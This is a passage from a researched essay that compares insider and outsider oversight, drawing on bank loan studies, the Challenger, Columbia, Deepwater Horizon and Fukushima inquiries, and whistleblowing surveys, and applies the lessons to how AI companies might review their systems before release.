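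Two other checks suggest that new chief executives chose sensibly which firms to back. In 2015 the central bank ended the policy and sent in auditors, who told banks to set aside more money, on average about 4 percent of income. The extra amount was about 1.45 percentage points smaller at banks that had changed chief executive during the crisis. This is a loose test of those newcomers' decisions, because chief executives lasted about three years on average and most of the newcomers had probably been replaced by then. Weak firms that borrowed from banks with new chief executives also invested more than similar firms that borrowed elsewhere. Tantri takes this as a sign that the newcomers had backed firms that were short of cash and turned away those beyond saving.

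In normal times, new and old chief executives treated weak firms alike. This agrees with the earlier study, most of whose retirements fell outside the crisis. It also fits Tantri's explanation, which has more to do with the timing of retirement than with pride. A chief executive close to retirement can postpone a loss until after leaving, while a newcomer will still be in the job when the loss arrives and so gains nothing by waiting. Chief executives also had a career incentive to report good profits. Among 63 who had retired, those whose banks' profits had grown faster than the median had a more than 40 percent higher chance of a company directorship or a regulatory post afterwards.

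If Tantri is right, a newcomer is useful because they will have to live with the result, a motive that an outsider brought in for one decision would lack. But at banks with little capital, newcomers kept making new loans to failing firms much as their predecessors had, probably because admitting the losses could still have endangered the bank. When Tantri repeated the test on the COVID-19 crisis, with five changes of chief executive, the result was similar but did not hold under the strictest set of controls.

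Newcomers elsewhere have sometimes had reasons to hide losses. In *Top Executive Turnover and Loan Loss Provisions*, Enomoto and Fukaya (2023) analysed 1,418 annual observations of Japanese regional banks from 2001 to 2020. Top executives who came from outside the bank, or who replaced someone forced out, set aside less for loan losses in their second year, which raised reported profits. Enomoto and Fukaya think that these executives had few allies inside and needed to look capable quickly. They contrast this with earlier research on German and Taiwanese banks. At 691 German savings banks, newcomers raised discretionary costs early on, particularly if they came from outside. At Taiwanese private banks, newcomers who followed a forced departure declared extra losses. Enomoto and Fukaya suggest that capital rules may have kept the Japanese executives from taking large losses in their first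 year. The newcomers in all three countries behaved differently even though none of them was responsible for the old loans.

### When the person who knew the borrower is away

A chief executive sees a loan book mostly as figures, while a loan officer may have visited borrowers at home and can more easily see what the bank loses by replacing someone.

Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, studied BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. The bank had little security for these loans, so it relied on what its officers knew about each client. When the usual officer was away, a client's chance of getting a new loan dropped by 1.18 percentage points, about a fifth of the 5.98 percent average. Clients applied less often, and the replacement approved a smaller share of their applications. Clients in good standing also became 21.5 percent more likely to fall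 behind on payments, and those already behind became 18.3 percent more likely to default.

Officers left for different reasons, and some had a far better chance than others to brief whoever took over.

| Why the officer left | Chance to brief a successor | Clients' access to new loans | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness | Almost none | Fell by 19.9% | More clients fell behind |
| Maternity leave | Months of notice | Similar fall, mostly because fewer clients applied | More late payments and defaults |
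| Resignation | A few weeks' notice, and a reputation to protect | No fall | More clients missed a payment, but defaults did not rise |
| Dismissal | Perhaps some time, but no motive | Largest fall | More late payments and defaults |

Illness is the closest of the four to a natural experiment, because officers fall ill regardless of the quality of their loans. Replacements for sick officers cut credit sharply to small borrowers and those with poor credit scores, and hardly at all to large borrowers and those with good scores. A replacement could see a shop owner's bad score but could not know that the owner had always paid in the end. Clients of sick officers also became about 13 percent more likely to borrow from another bank, so some of those who lost credit were probably sound, and stopping their credit was needless or nearly so.

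When officers resigned and had a few weeks to hand over their work, their clients kept their access to credit. These officers usually had a job waiting at another bank, and in a small industry where people know each other, they did not want a reputation for leaving a mess behind. The clients' continued access to credit is real-world support for the row in the earlier worked example in which the official receives the user's information. It also suggests that companies can get that result with fairly little effort, provided the person leaving has both the time and a reason to help.

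The evidence from dismissals suggests the opposite. Defaults had already begun to rise in the month before an officer was fired, and afterwards approvals fell most for the officer's longest-standing clients. Drexler and Schoar suspect that poor officers had been renewing loans to failing old clients to hide their mistakes. A replacement who didn't know those clients' history may have been what the bank needed, although replacements also had a reason to report bad clients early so they could start with a clean list.

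Staff turnover can do similar damage across whole banks. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high turnover weakens the information banks produce, raises their risk and lowers their performance. The effects were stronger when banks lost experience and expertise.

Doering (2018), in *Risks, Returns, and Relational Lending*, shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of closeness in the same group of loan officers. At a Latin American bank that lends to very small businesses, officers spent at least two hours with each applicant, usually over several visits, and talked to the neighbours. They also inherited about a fifth of their clients from colleagues, and mostly knew these clients only as names on a list. Branch managers assigned the inherited clients almost at random, and before the transfer these clients had repaid about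 as well as others. The original officers rarely passed on their impressions, because the standard forms had no place for such detail.

Officers could send a client who fell behind to the collections department, which ended the relationship. They were less likely to do this to clients they had approved themselves. One officer said that it felt different when "I'm not the one who gave him the loan". This is the responsibility effect that was hard to replicate in the laboratory. But clients missed fewer payments when they had a personal tie to their officer, so giving such a client another month was often reasonable.

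Once officers had approved a loan, they rarely saw the client again. As contact faded, clients paid less reliably, but officers remained just as committed to them. Something similar may happen to managers who launch an AI system, know it well for a few months and then move on to other work. The head of claims in the earlier insurance example may have stayed loyal to the system after losing an insider's knowledge of it.

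### Reviews that staff try to avoid

A bank could leave loans with the officers who know them and pass only the worrying ones to someone else, but the officer's own rating usually determines which loans are worrying. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, examined commercial lending decisions in an organization that used closer monitoring and new decision-makers to reduce escalation. Both measures worked to some extent. But some lenders resisted lowering a borrower's rating when a downgrade would prompt the organization to intervene, and became more committed to those borrowers. McNamara and colleagues called this behavior intervention avoidance.

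A lender can do this without lying. Suppose a bank rates loans from 1 (safe) to 10 and sends any rated 6 or above to a separate review team. An officer has a loan that could be a 5 or a 6. A 6 means extra paperwork, awkward questions and perhaps the loss of a client, so the officer writes 5 and means to look again next quarter. The reviewers never see the loan, and the bank's summary of risky loans looks better than it should.

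How much this matters depends on how many cases officers hold back. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers working alone would stop 30 percent of bad loans, and that outside reviewers would stop 60 percent of the bad loans that reach them. If officers fund every bad loan they hold back, adding reviewers stops more bad loans only if officers pass on more than half of them. If officers pass on less than half, the bank stops fewer bad loans than it would without the reviewers, even though the reviewers are stricter.

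AI companies face the same problem if a test result triggers an outside review and the people running the test want to avoid one. They can choose an easier version of the test or decide that a borderline score needs another run. The obvious remedy is for reviewers to pick some cases themselves, at random, from the raw results. This takes the reviewers time, but what they see then no longer depends entirely on an insider's rating.

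### Outsiders who stay outside

A new chief executive soon becomes an insider. Outside directors and bank examiners remain outsiders for as long as they hold the job, so they are a better guide to permanent oversight.

Companies normally choose their own directors, which makes it hard to tell whether outsiders improve a company or good companies appoint outsiders. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas avoided this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) by studying American law and stock exchange rules of the early 2000s that forced many companies to add outside directors, however well they were doing. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and got worse at companies where information was hard to get. The researchers judged this difficulty partly by how many stock analysts followed a company and how much their forecasts disagreed.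 The average effect of outsiders is therefore not very informative, because it combines companies they helped with companies they harmed. An AI company's board would need to know whether outsiders can easily learn about the company it oversees.

Outside directors can also easily leave instead of intervening. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, found that after an outside director left unexpectedly, companies performed worse, had to correct their accounts more often, and faced more lawsuits for securities fraud. Directors who foresee bad news can resign to protect their reputations and avoid a great deal of work. Having little to lose may help a director stop a failing activity, but it also makes it easier to resign and let the activity continue.

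Bank examiners allow a cleaner comparison because American law makes federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses this rotation to compare the two groups. Although both apply the same rules and rating scale, federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners later reversed some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often.

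The researchers also found that more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests that the federal examiners were right to be tougher. They traced the leniency to the weight that state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources. They found no evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. This is good evidence for detachment from the local economy, where a failed bank means closed shops and angry voters. The federal examiners still inspected the banks themselves, so they were no further from the information than the state examiners were.

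Physical distance from the banks had the opposite effect. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after regulators closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt relative to their capital and ran a higher risk of failure than similar banks in the same area. The rules for these banks had not changed, but their supervisors now worked further away. The banks became riskier even though local supervisors may be too sympathetic to the banks they see every week.

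An organization can therefore shield overseers from the losses a halt would cause while keeping them close to the evidence. The federal examiners had that arrangement and seem to have done well. Sending a decision to headquarters often does the reverse, because headquarters sees less of the system but still needs the revenue.

### How far loans resemble AI systems

Detachment helped most when the previous decision-maker had something to hide or would leave before the losses appeared, as with the dismissed Chilean officers and the Indian chief executives who were in office during the financial crisis. It helped least when only one person had the important knowledge and that person fell ill. Both situations can occur in an AI company, perhaps in the same team.

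Losing the insider probably does somewhat less harm with AI than with small loans. BancoEstado lost some loyalty, since some clients seem to have repaid because they liked their loan officer, but an AI system does not behave worse because its usual operator is away. Companies can also record every exchange a system has, whereas nobody transcribed the conversations in borrowers' kitchens. A new reviewer can in principle read those records, but there may be millions of them, and the insider's main advantage is knowing which few to read.

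Other differences make AI harder to oversee. A bad loan usually becomes apparent within a year or two, so a bank can check its officers' judgment against thousands of results. Serious harm from an AI system may be rare or unprecedented, so an overseer may never find out whether their threshold was sensible. Bad loans also cost the bank that made them, and Tantri's newcomers were careful because the losses would reach their own accounts. But much of the damage from an AI system could fall on people outside the company, and even a newcomer with years ahead in the job might never have to answer for it.

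Bank records, like the laboratory experiments, do not show the effects of daily use. Loan officers and chief executives make decisions about loans, but they do not use loans to do their work as a programmer uses a coding assistant, and none of them had to give up a tool they used every day.

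## Accident inquiries: who saw the danger and who could stop

Accident inquiries cover far fewer decisions than bank records, which span thousands but seldom show what anyone knew on a given day. Investigators can demand memos, emails and testimony, so they can work out hour by hour who saw the danger and who had the power to halt the operation. In three of the four disasters considered here, two involving space shuttles and one an oil rig, people let a dangerous operation continue. In the fourth, at a Japanese nuclear plant, distant officials ordered a halt and the on-site manager ignored the order.

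### Challenger and the O-rings

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints between segments. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that June, traced the fault to 1977. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, ran a test that year in which the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, objected to the design, but it stayed largely unchanged. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas ate 0.053 inches into one of them.

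The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term normalization of deviance to explain how engineers came to accept booster damage. She spent about ten years on the records and looked back on that work in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). When a booster came back damaged, engineers first treated the damage as a possible danger. They then analysed it, worked out how much the joint could stand, and classed the risk as acceptable. A successful next flight became a precedent for flying with the same damage again.

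By 1984 the engineers had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. They accepted that margin of about 5 percent. Then, in April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, though gas had damaged it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal notice that reviewers had to address the problem before each flight. He attributed the failure to a leak test run at too low a pressure, and then waived the constraint six times in a row.

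The Presidential Commission thought NASA had accepted growing risks because it "got away with it last time". Vaughan came to think nobody had broken the rules. At NASA, a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review. "Acceptable risk" also appeared on the charts for other parts of the shuttle. She called the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The engineers who later argued against launching Challenger had themselves written the analyses that made the damage acceptable.

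This is strong evidence that people close to a hazard get used to it, but Vaughan probably overstates how far the engineers' alarm had faded. She reads the word "catastrophe" in a July 1985 memo by the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly as a routine category in NASA's paperwork. But Boisjoly also wrote in the memo of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and he complained to Vaughan that her account made the engineers "sound like puppets". His colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" and came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When later asked whether he had told anyone this, Ebeling replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Both men saw the danger and thought it serious, but neither had the authority to ground the shuttle.

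### What reached the officials above

Vaughan uses her other term, structural secrecy, to explain why nobody higher up intervened. Before each flight, NASA held four levels of review. At the lowest, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. The top review, Vaughan found, spent ten minutes on two pages that omitted the contradictory data. After a cold launch in January 1985, an 18-page briefing that named low temperature as a risk was cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. Jesse Moore, who ran the top review, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, never learned of the launch constraint or the waivers. NASA's outside safety reviewers were independent, but they rarely inspected and relied on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

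Missing information was not the only reason flights continued. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a full history of the damage, which the Presidential Commission judged detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the managers also concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters officials, who were far from the hardware, accepted that judgment and let the flights continue.

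Someone who did not work closely with the hardware could have spotted one of the warning signs. Three of the 20 flights launched with the joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer had O-ring damage, compared with all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. On the night before the launch, managers looked only at the damaged flights, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no apparent pattern. An outsider with the full list could have found the pattern in a few minutes, but would first have had to ask for data on the undamaged flights.

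### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted a low of 18°F at the launch site. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah spoke by telephone with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest launch so far. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy protested that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

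Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting, showing photographs of soot from earlier flights and a sketch of the joint, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided among themselves, and Thiokol returned to the call recommending a launch. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

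Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That night its managers came to believe that they had to prove the booster would fail, and they couldn't. The evidence about the cold hardly changed during the call, but the managers came to want more of it before they would stop. They were further from the hardware than Boisjoly, but they were no more impartial, because NASA was their largest concern that evening. The commission concluded that they had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer.

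The officials who could have cancelled the launch never heard about the argument. About half an hour after the call, Mulloy and his superior telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known. He said this with hindsight, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. This suggests that a distant official with an insider's information might have made a better decision.

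### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA staff spotted the strike on film the next day. During Columbia's two weeks in orbit, engineers tried and failed to get military photographs of the damage. On 1 February, hot air entered the wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), counted three requests for images and eight missed opportunities.

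The engineers analysing the strike agreed that they needed pictures of the damage. They sent one request through their own department instead of through the managers running the mission, who therefore treated it as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. Another manager had already started arranging for pictures with the Defense Department when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the work stopped. Managers wanted the engineers to show that the pictures were "mandatory", which was hard to do without knowing how bad the damage was. On 24 January, Ham's team heard that the strike would mean repairs after landing but posed no danger to the flight, an assessment missing from the official minutes.

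Some of this confidence also came from the engineers' own reasoning. Their computer model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles, but they discounted the result because they thought the model overestimated damage. Rodney Rocha, who had pressed for photographs, wrote on 26 January that there was no safety issue. Foam had hit shuttles before without disaster, and Ham said at the meeting that they had seen pieces of this size.

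Some of the most persistent doubts came from people outside the program. Michael Card, a safety manager at NASA headquarters, asked three officials about getting the photographs. The last agreed to accept a military offer only if it did not interfere with other work, and no picture was taken. Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at another NASA center, asked a colleague whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best". He simulated a landing with two flat tires, though no one had formally asked him to. But he sent his worst results to only a few people and the reassuring ones to many more. These outsiders had less reason than Ham to protect the schedule, but neither had the authority to order the photographs, and neither pushed hard enough to get them.

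It is also unclear what a halt could have achieved by then. Nobody could undo the launch, which left only a repair or a rescue in orbit. Furniss reported from a congressional hearing that year that nobody knew whether photographs would have changed the outcome.

### An authority with no budget to protect

NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the board found that the agency did not work this way. Much of the money for NASA's safety offices came from the programs they were supposed to check. The Challenger inquiry had called for an independent safety office in 1986, and government auditors found in 1990 that NASA still did not have one.

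The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA quotes the board as saying that this authority "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have imposed a launch constraint and then waived it himself. The board also wanted an independent safety function with the power to stop flight preparations or intervene after launch.

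Like the federal bank examiners, these engineers would see the evidence directly but would lose nothing from a halt. An AI company could set up a similar team that understands the model, sees the raw test results and gains nothing from an early release. A team independent of the schedule could still become used to warning signs, though. NASA's engineers accepted O-ring damage and foam strikes partly because their own analyses supported doing so, and an independent team that had watched fifty harmless strikes might well have done the same.

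### Deepwater Horizon and the pressure test

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were getting ready to leave a well in the Gulf of Mexico that they had just sealed with cement. BP owned most of the well and had hired the rig from Transocean. To check the seal, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean oil or gas was leaking in.

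The pressure in the drill pipe rose again, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, but a second pipe into the same well, the kill line, showed no pressure. The crew explained the drill pipe reading as a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up supposedly pressed on a rubber seal and raised the reading. They watched the kill line instead, and by 7:55 p.m. they were satisfied, according to an early account of BP's own investigation quoted in Emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010). They then continued replacing the heavy fluid in the well with seawater, removing the weight that held down the oil and gas. Less than two hours later the well blew out, and eleven men died.

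The National Academies blamed the decision to proceed after repeated tests had indicated that the cement had failed. Everyone on the rig had the right to stop the job, and their own lives depended on the result, but that right was useful only to someone who thought there was a reason to stop. The men were less expert than their position suggests, since neither BP nor the regulator had a standard procedure for this test. They were also weeks behind schedule, which gave them a reason to welcome an innocent explanation of the results.

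An engineer in Houston, further from the rig, did see the problem. Shortly before nine that evening, one of BP's managers on the rig mentioned the two readings to the engineer, who replied that a properly run test could not produce them. The manager said he was satisfied, and the engineer did not pursue the matter. Less than a week after the blowout, one of BP's men from the rig was still defending the bladder effect in an email to senior engineers. *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary from Bartlit Beck, the law firm of the official inquiry's chief counsel, calls such explanations "facially implausible". A BP vice president answered the email with a string of question marks, but by then everyone knew the cement had failed.

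### Fukushima and the order to stop the water

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its reactors began to overheat. By the following evening, workers at reactor 1 had used up their fresh water and started pumping in seawater from fire engines. About twenty minutes later a senior executive of TEPCO, the company that owned the plant, telephoned from the prime minister's office, where officials were discussing whether seawater might restart a nuclear chain reaction. He told the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping because the government had not yet approved using seawater. TEPCO's headquarters in Tokyo backed the instruction.

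Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping no matter what he said next, then ordered a stop over the video link so that Tokyo could hear it. For two months TEPCO believed, and told the public, that pumping had paused for 55 minutes.

People who would leave decisions to those on the spot often cite Yoshida's refusal to obey the officials in Tokyo. He could see that the reactor needed water at once, while the officials were more senior but had only a general worry. The case also shows that a halt is not always the cautious choice, because the officials wanted to stop the emergency cooling.

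Yoshida's decision was sensible given what he knew, but later findings suggest that it probably did little for reactor 1. TEPCO's own analysis in May 2011 indicated that most of the reactor's fuel had melted by the morning of 12 March, many hours before the seawater arrived. In 2013 the company reported that some of the water from the fire engines had run off into other pipes. Researchers at Japan's institute for nuclear decommissioning estimated in 2016 that almost none of it had reached the reactor's core before 23 March. Neither Yoshida nor those in Tokyo knew where the water was going. On the first evening, people at the plant had also believed for hours that an emergency cooling system was working when it had largely stopped. With the power out and the instruments dead, they could learn much less than usual from being on site.

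Yoshida had encountered the danger three years before he defied TEPCO's headquarters in 2011. In 2008 he was running a department at headquarters, away from the plant, when engineers there calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant. There was still time to prepare, but the company sent the estimate out for further study and did not build new defences.

### How the two arguments fare

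The argument for detachment is right that people can get used to a danger. Engineers who had studied burnt O-rings and foam strikes for years came to accept them, as much through careful analysis as through carelessness. The rig is a weaker example because its crew explained away an unfamiliar reading in a few hours.

The other half of that argument, that outsiders would have stopped, has much less support. Moore and Aldrich never got the chance. Headquarters received a full briefing on the O-rings and let the flights continue. The Houston engineer saw that the readings made no sense but accepted a colleague's assurance. The only distant people who ordered a halt were those in Tokyo, and they chose the wrong thing to stop.

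People near the work or its data were better at noticing danger, and they were the first to see the burnt rubber, the foam on film and the odd pressure. But noticing rarely led to a halt, and the obstacle was much the same on both shuttles. Mulloy and Ham ranked between the engineers and the top officials. Because they were removed from the hardware, they received conclusions instead of evidence, yet they were still close enough to the schedule to feel every delay. Salgado-Criado proposes that operations managers oversee AI systems. These managers are in a similar position, so his proposal looks risky unless someone else protects them from deadline pressure.

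### What inquiries leave out

All this rests on a few famous disasters, which investigators studied because they ended badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers object before 20 of 200 launches and managers heed them 18 times. If one of the two launches where managers overrode the objection explodes, investigators will find an ignored warning, and readers will conclude that managers ignore warnings, even though these managers heeded 90 percent of them.

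In the similar case of Challenger, Vaughan found that the booster engineers who lost the argument against launching in January 1986 had earlier won a two-month delay. NASA had also postponed Challenger's last flight three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times. So many delays suggest that NASA did sometimes act on bad news.

Knowing the outcome also affects which evidence investigators look for. The Presidential Commission had only three months, and its staff suggested witnesses who could explain the flawed decisions. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the telephone conference. Vaughan found that the commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favoured it. Engineers who worked closely with the hardware had therefore disagreed about the danger, although a reader of the public hearings might suppose that they had all shared one view.

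Needless stops are harder still to study. If NASA had waited for warmer weather and Challenger had flown safely, nobody could have said whether the delay had been needed to save the seven crew members. Comparing insiders with outsiders would require a record of every objection each group made, including objections to flights that went well. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2023), Vaughan tries to correct part of the imbalance by comparing Challenger with American air traffic control, where controllers handle small departures from plan all day and mostly get it right.

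## Whistleblowing research: who reports and what follows

Surveys of whistleblowing can count the people who saw a problem and kept quiet, which accident inquiries seldom do. Researchers usually define whistleblowing as reporting illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices in one's own organization to someone who can do something about them. This includes telling a supervisor in private, but not complaining to a friend.

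Whistleblowers notice trouble and report it, but like Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol, they usually can't stop the work. Whistleblowing research therefore helps to show who sees a danger and who is willing to report it, but is much less useful for learning whether the person they tell then orders a halt.

### Who uncovers fraud

Fraud is better documented than most wrongdoing because it often ends in a lawsuit. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started from shareholder suits filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Removing suits that looked frivolous left 216 cases of alleged fraud. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought it to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called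 the whistleblower.

In about a third of the cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. The researchers compared who exposed the fraud in the other 152 and traced what later happened to some of those people.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | What followed for them |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Most whose names came out lost their jobs or duties, though a few won large rewards |
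| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | Unknown |
| Financial analysts | about 14% | No more promotions than other analysts, but fewer demotions |
| Industry regulators | 13% | Unknown |
| Journalists | 13% | Better career moves than comparable colleagues |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Half lost the client |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% | Unknown |

Dyck and colleagues explain this spread with Hayek's argument about local knowledge. Employees, industry regulators and analysts come across signs of fraud in their ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to look for them. They estimate that having to rely on information from outside the company made a potential whistleblower 15 percentage points less likely to be the one who exposed a fraud.

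That advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. Journalists' share then rose to 24 percent, presumably because a big scandal justifies months of investigation. This is somewhat encouraging for outside oversight of AI, where the stakes may be very large. But a fraudulent company has to publish accounts that outsiders can examine, whereas a dangerous training run may leave no evidence outside the company.

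The employees' 17 percent is also low given how often they were probably in a position to report. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, could happen without several employees knowing. If they are right, then in most cases employees knew about the fraud but someone else revealed it first.

Employees do better in a broader collection of cases. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 frauds from 143 countries and territories. Most were much smaller than Enron, with a median loss of $104,000, and a typical one lasted 12 months before detection. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), and 55 percent of the tips came from employees, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against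 fraud* adds that tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method.

Customers supplied another 21 percent of the tips and vendors 11 percent. Both groups are outside the company but deal with it constantly, so they don't fit the usual division between insiders and outsiders. A clerk who uses an AI system at an insurance firm has the same relationship to the company that built it. The clerk is an embedded user of the system but has no friends on the development team and no stake in its launch.

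### Who speaks up

In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board, an American government agency, sent a survey to 71,970 federal employees, and 42,020 gave usable answers. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, used the survey to compare people who had reported wrongdoing with people who had seen it and told nobody. Of the 3,770 who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, 1,764 had told someone with the power to act and 1,312 had told no one. The researchers left out most of the rest, who had told only friends, relatives or co-workers, or someone they did not identify. About 57 percent of the people compared had reported.

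Only 359 whistleblowers went to an outside body such as the police, Congress or the press, and 272 of those had also reported inside their agency. The other 87, about 5 percent of all the whistleblowers, reported only to outsiders. An outside overseer who waits for insiders to get in touch will hear about few problems that managers haven't already heard about.

Most of this wrongdoing was unlike a dangerous AI system. Sixty percent was waste, such as a badly managed program, and only 4 percent was a danger to public health or safety. Whistleblowers also normally accuse somebody, whereas an engineer worried by a test result may be accusing nobody. That should make it easier to speak up, although colleagues could still lose a year's work if the project stops.

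Attachment to an organization can go with either less or more reporting. Dungan and colleagues measured loyalty by asking how far employees worried that a report would harm their agency's reputation or their relations with co-workers. Each point on this four-point scale went with about 12 percent lower odds of having reported. Each point of concern for others, on a five-point scale, went with 32 percent higher odds. But the measure of concern for others included the statement "I am prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". People who care deeply about an organization may therefore be ready to report it, if they care more about its purpose than about its reputation.

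In an experiment reported in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked 142 people online to write a short essay on either why being just matters more than being loyal or why the reverse is true. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who wrote in favour of justice averaged 4.98, against 4.47 for those who favoured loyalty. The essay topic made almost no difference when the offender was a stranger (5.48 against 5.37) but a large difference when the offender was a close relative (4.44 against 3.56). A repeat with 151 people found a smaller gap in the same direction. This suggests that a detached person needs less encouragement to report, because they have no loyalty to overcome.

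Researchers have long been unsure how closeness to a wrongdoer affects people's willingness to report. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a much-cited meta-analysis of 26 samples with 18,781 people, unexpectedly found that people closer to a wrongdoer were more willing to report. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) partly explained this by separating friendship from rank. Across 22 experiments, people were 0.46 standard deviations less willing to report someone they liked or felt close to, and 0.34 standard deviations more willing to report someone near their own rank than a superior. In one of the friendship experiments, Chinese software engineers imagined that their team leader had asked them to hide a failing project from senior management. Those who felt close to the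 person involved were 0.61 standard deviations less willing to report it.

The two effects work against each other in an ordinary office, because people tend to make friends with colleagues of their own rank. The easiest person to report is a peer the reporter doesn't particularly like. The new clerk in the earlier insurance example would find it hard to report the head of claims, even if they barely know each other, because the head is four ranks higher.

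A close team can also make its members more willing to report outsiders. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, returned to the federal survey and compared witnesses by how strongly they agreed that "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork" existed in their unit. When the wrongdoer belonged to the unit, the chance of a report fell from 61 percent in the least cooperative units to 48 percent in the most cooperative. When the wrongdoer was outside it, the chance rose from 42 percent to 59 percent. Bergemann and Aven think whistleblowers feel safer if their own colleagues will stand by them.

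Bergemann and Aven's result depends on knowing where the wrongdoing took place, and the two studies of this survey disagree about that. Bergemann and Aven put about half of it inside the witness's own unit, while Dungan and colleagues put nearly all of it there. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because people who reported a colleague may have found their unit less friendly afterwards. But the result held when Bergemann and Aven excluded everyone who had met with a bad reaction, and it appeared again in an experiment with 294 people who read invented cases. For an AI company, it suggests keeping safety reviewers together in their own team, since reviewers scattered among the developers may come to see the developers as teammates to protect.

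Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that longer-serving employees tended to report more, perhaps because they have more influence and are harder to dismiss. Dungan and colleagues found that length of service, education and supervisory rank together added almost nothing to their predictions. Neither finding supports the argument from habit, which predicts that employees report less as they get used to what goes on. However, years in an organization are a poor measure of habituation to one system, since someone who has worked for an agency for twenty years may have first seen a particular program last month.

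### Intention and action

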